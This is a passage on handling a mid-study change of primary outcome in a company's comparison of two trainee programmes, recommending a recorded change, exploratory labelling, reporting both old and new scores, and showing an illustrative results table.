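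This does not work if the experimenter has already seen the graph for all 200 trainees and proposed the change because of it. Waiting for weeks six to ten would not help, because B's group may have more fast learners by chance, and they will probably go on learning fast. The original score should remain the main one, and the company should label any finding about speed as exploratory until it has tested that finding on new trainees. Evans suggests a similar approach for very large trials, with a first stage to find the outcome and a second stage to test it using only later data.

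The analyst should record the date of the change and give a copy of the new formula and decision rule to somebody outside the experiment before anyone compares the programmes. The analyst can wait until the end to tell the trainers, since knowing might affect how they teach. The results from the first weeks already exist, so nobody can lower them to make the later gain look bigger.

Finally, the company should *report both scores*, along with the reason for the change and who made it. CONSORT's 2025 version asks medical researchers to do much the same, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The results for the 140 trainees might look like this:

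| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Level in week ten (old score) | 72 | 69 |
| Weekly gain | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| New score | 79.5 | 81.5 |

A leads by 3 points on the old score, and B leads by 2 on the new one. A reader who sees both scores can tell that the case for B depends on whether its trainees keep improving faster for more than three weeks after the course. The company can check this by measuring the same trainees again in week fifteen.
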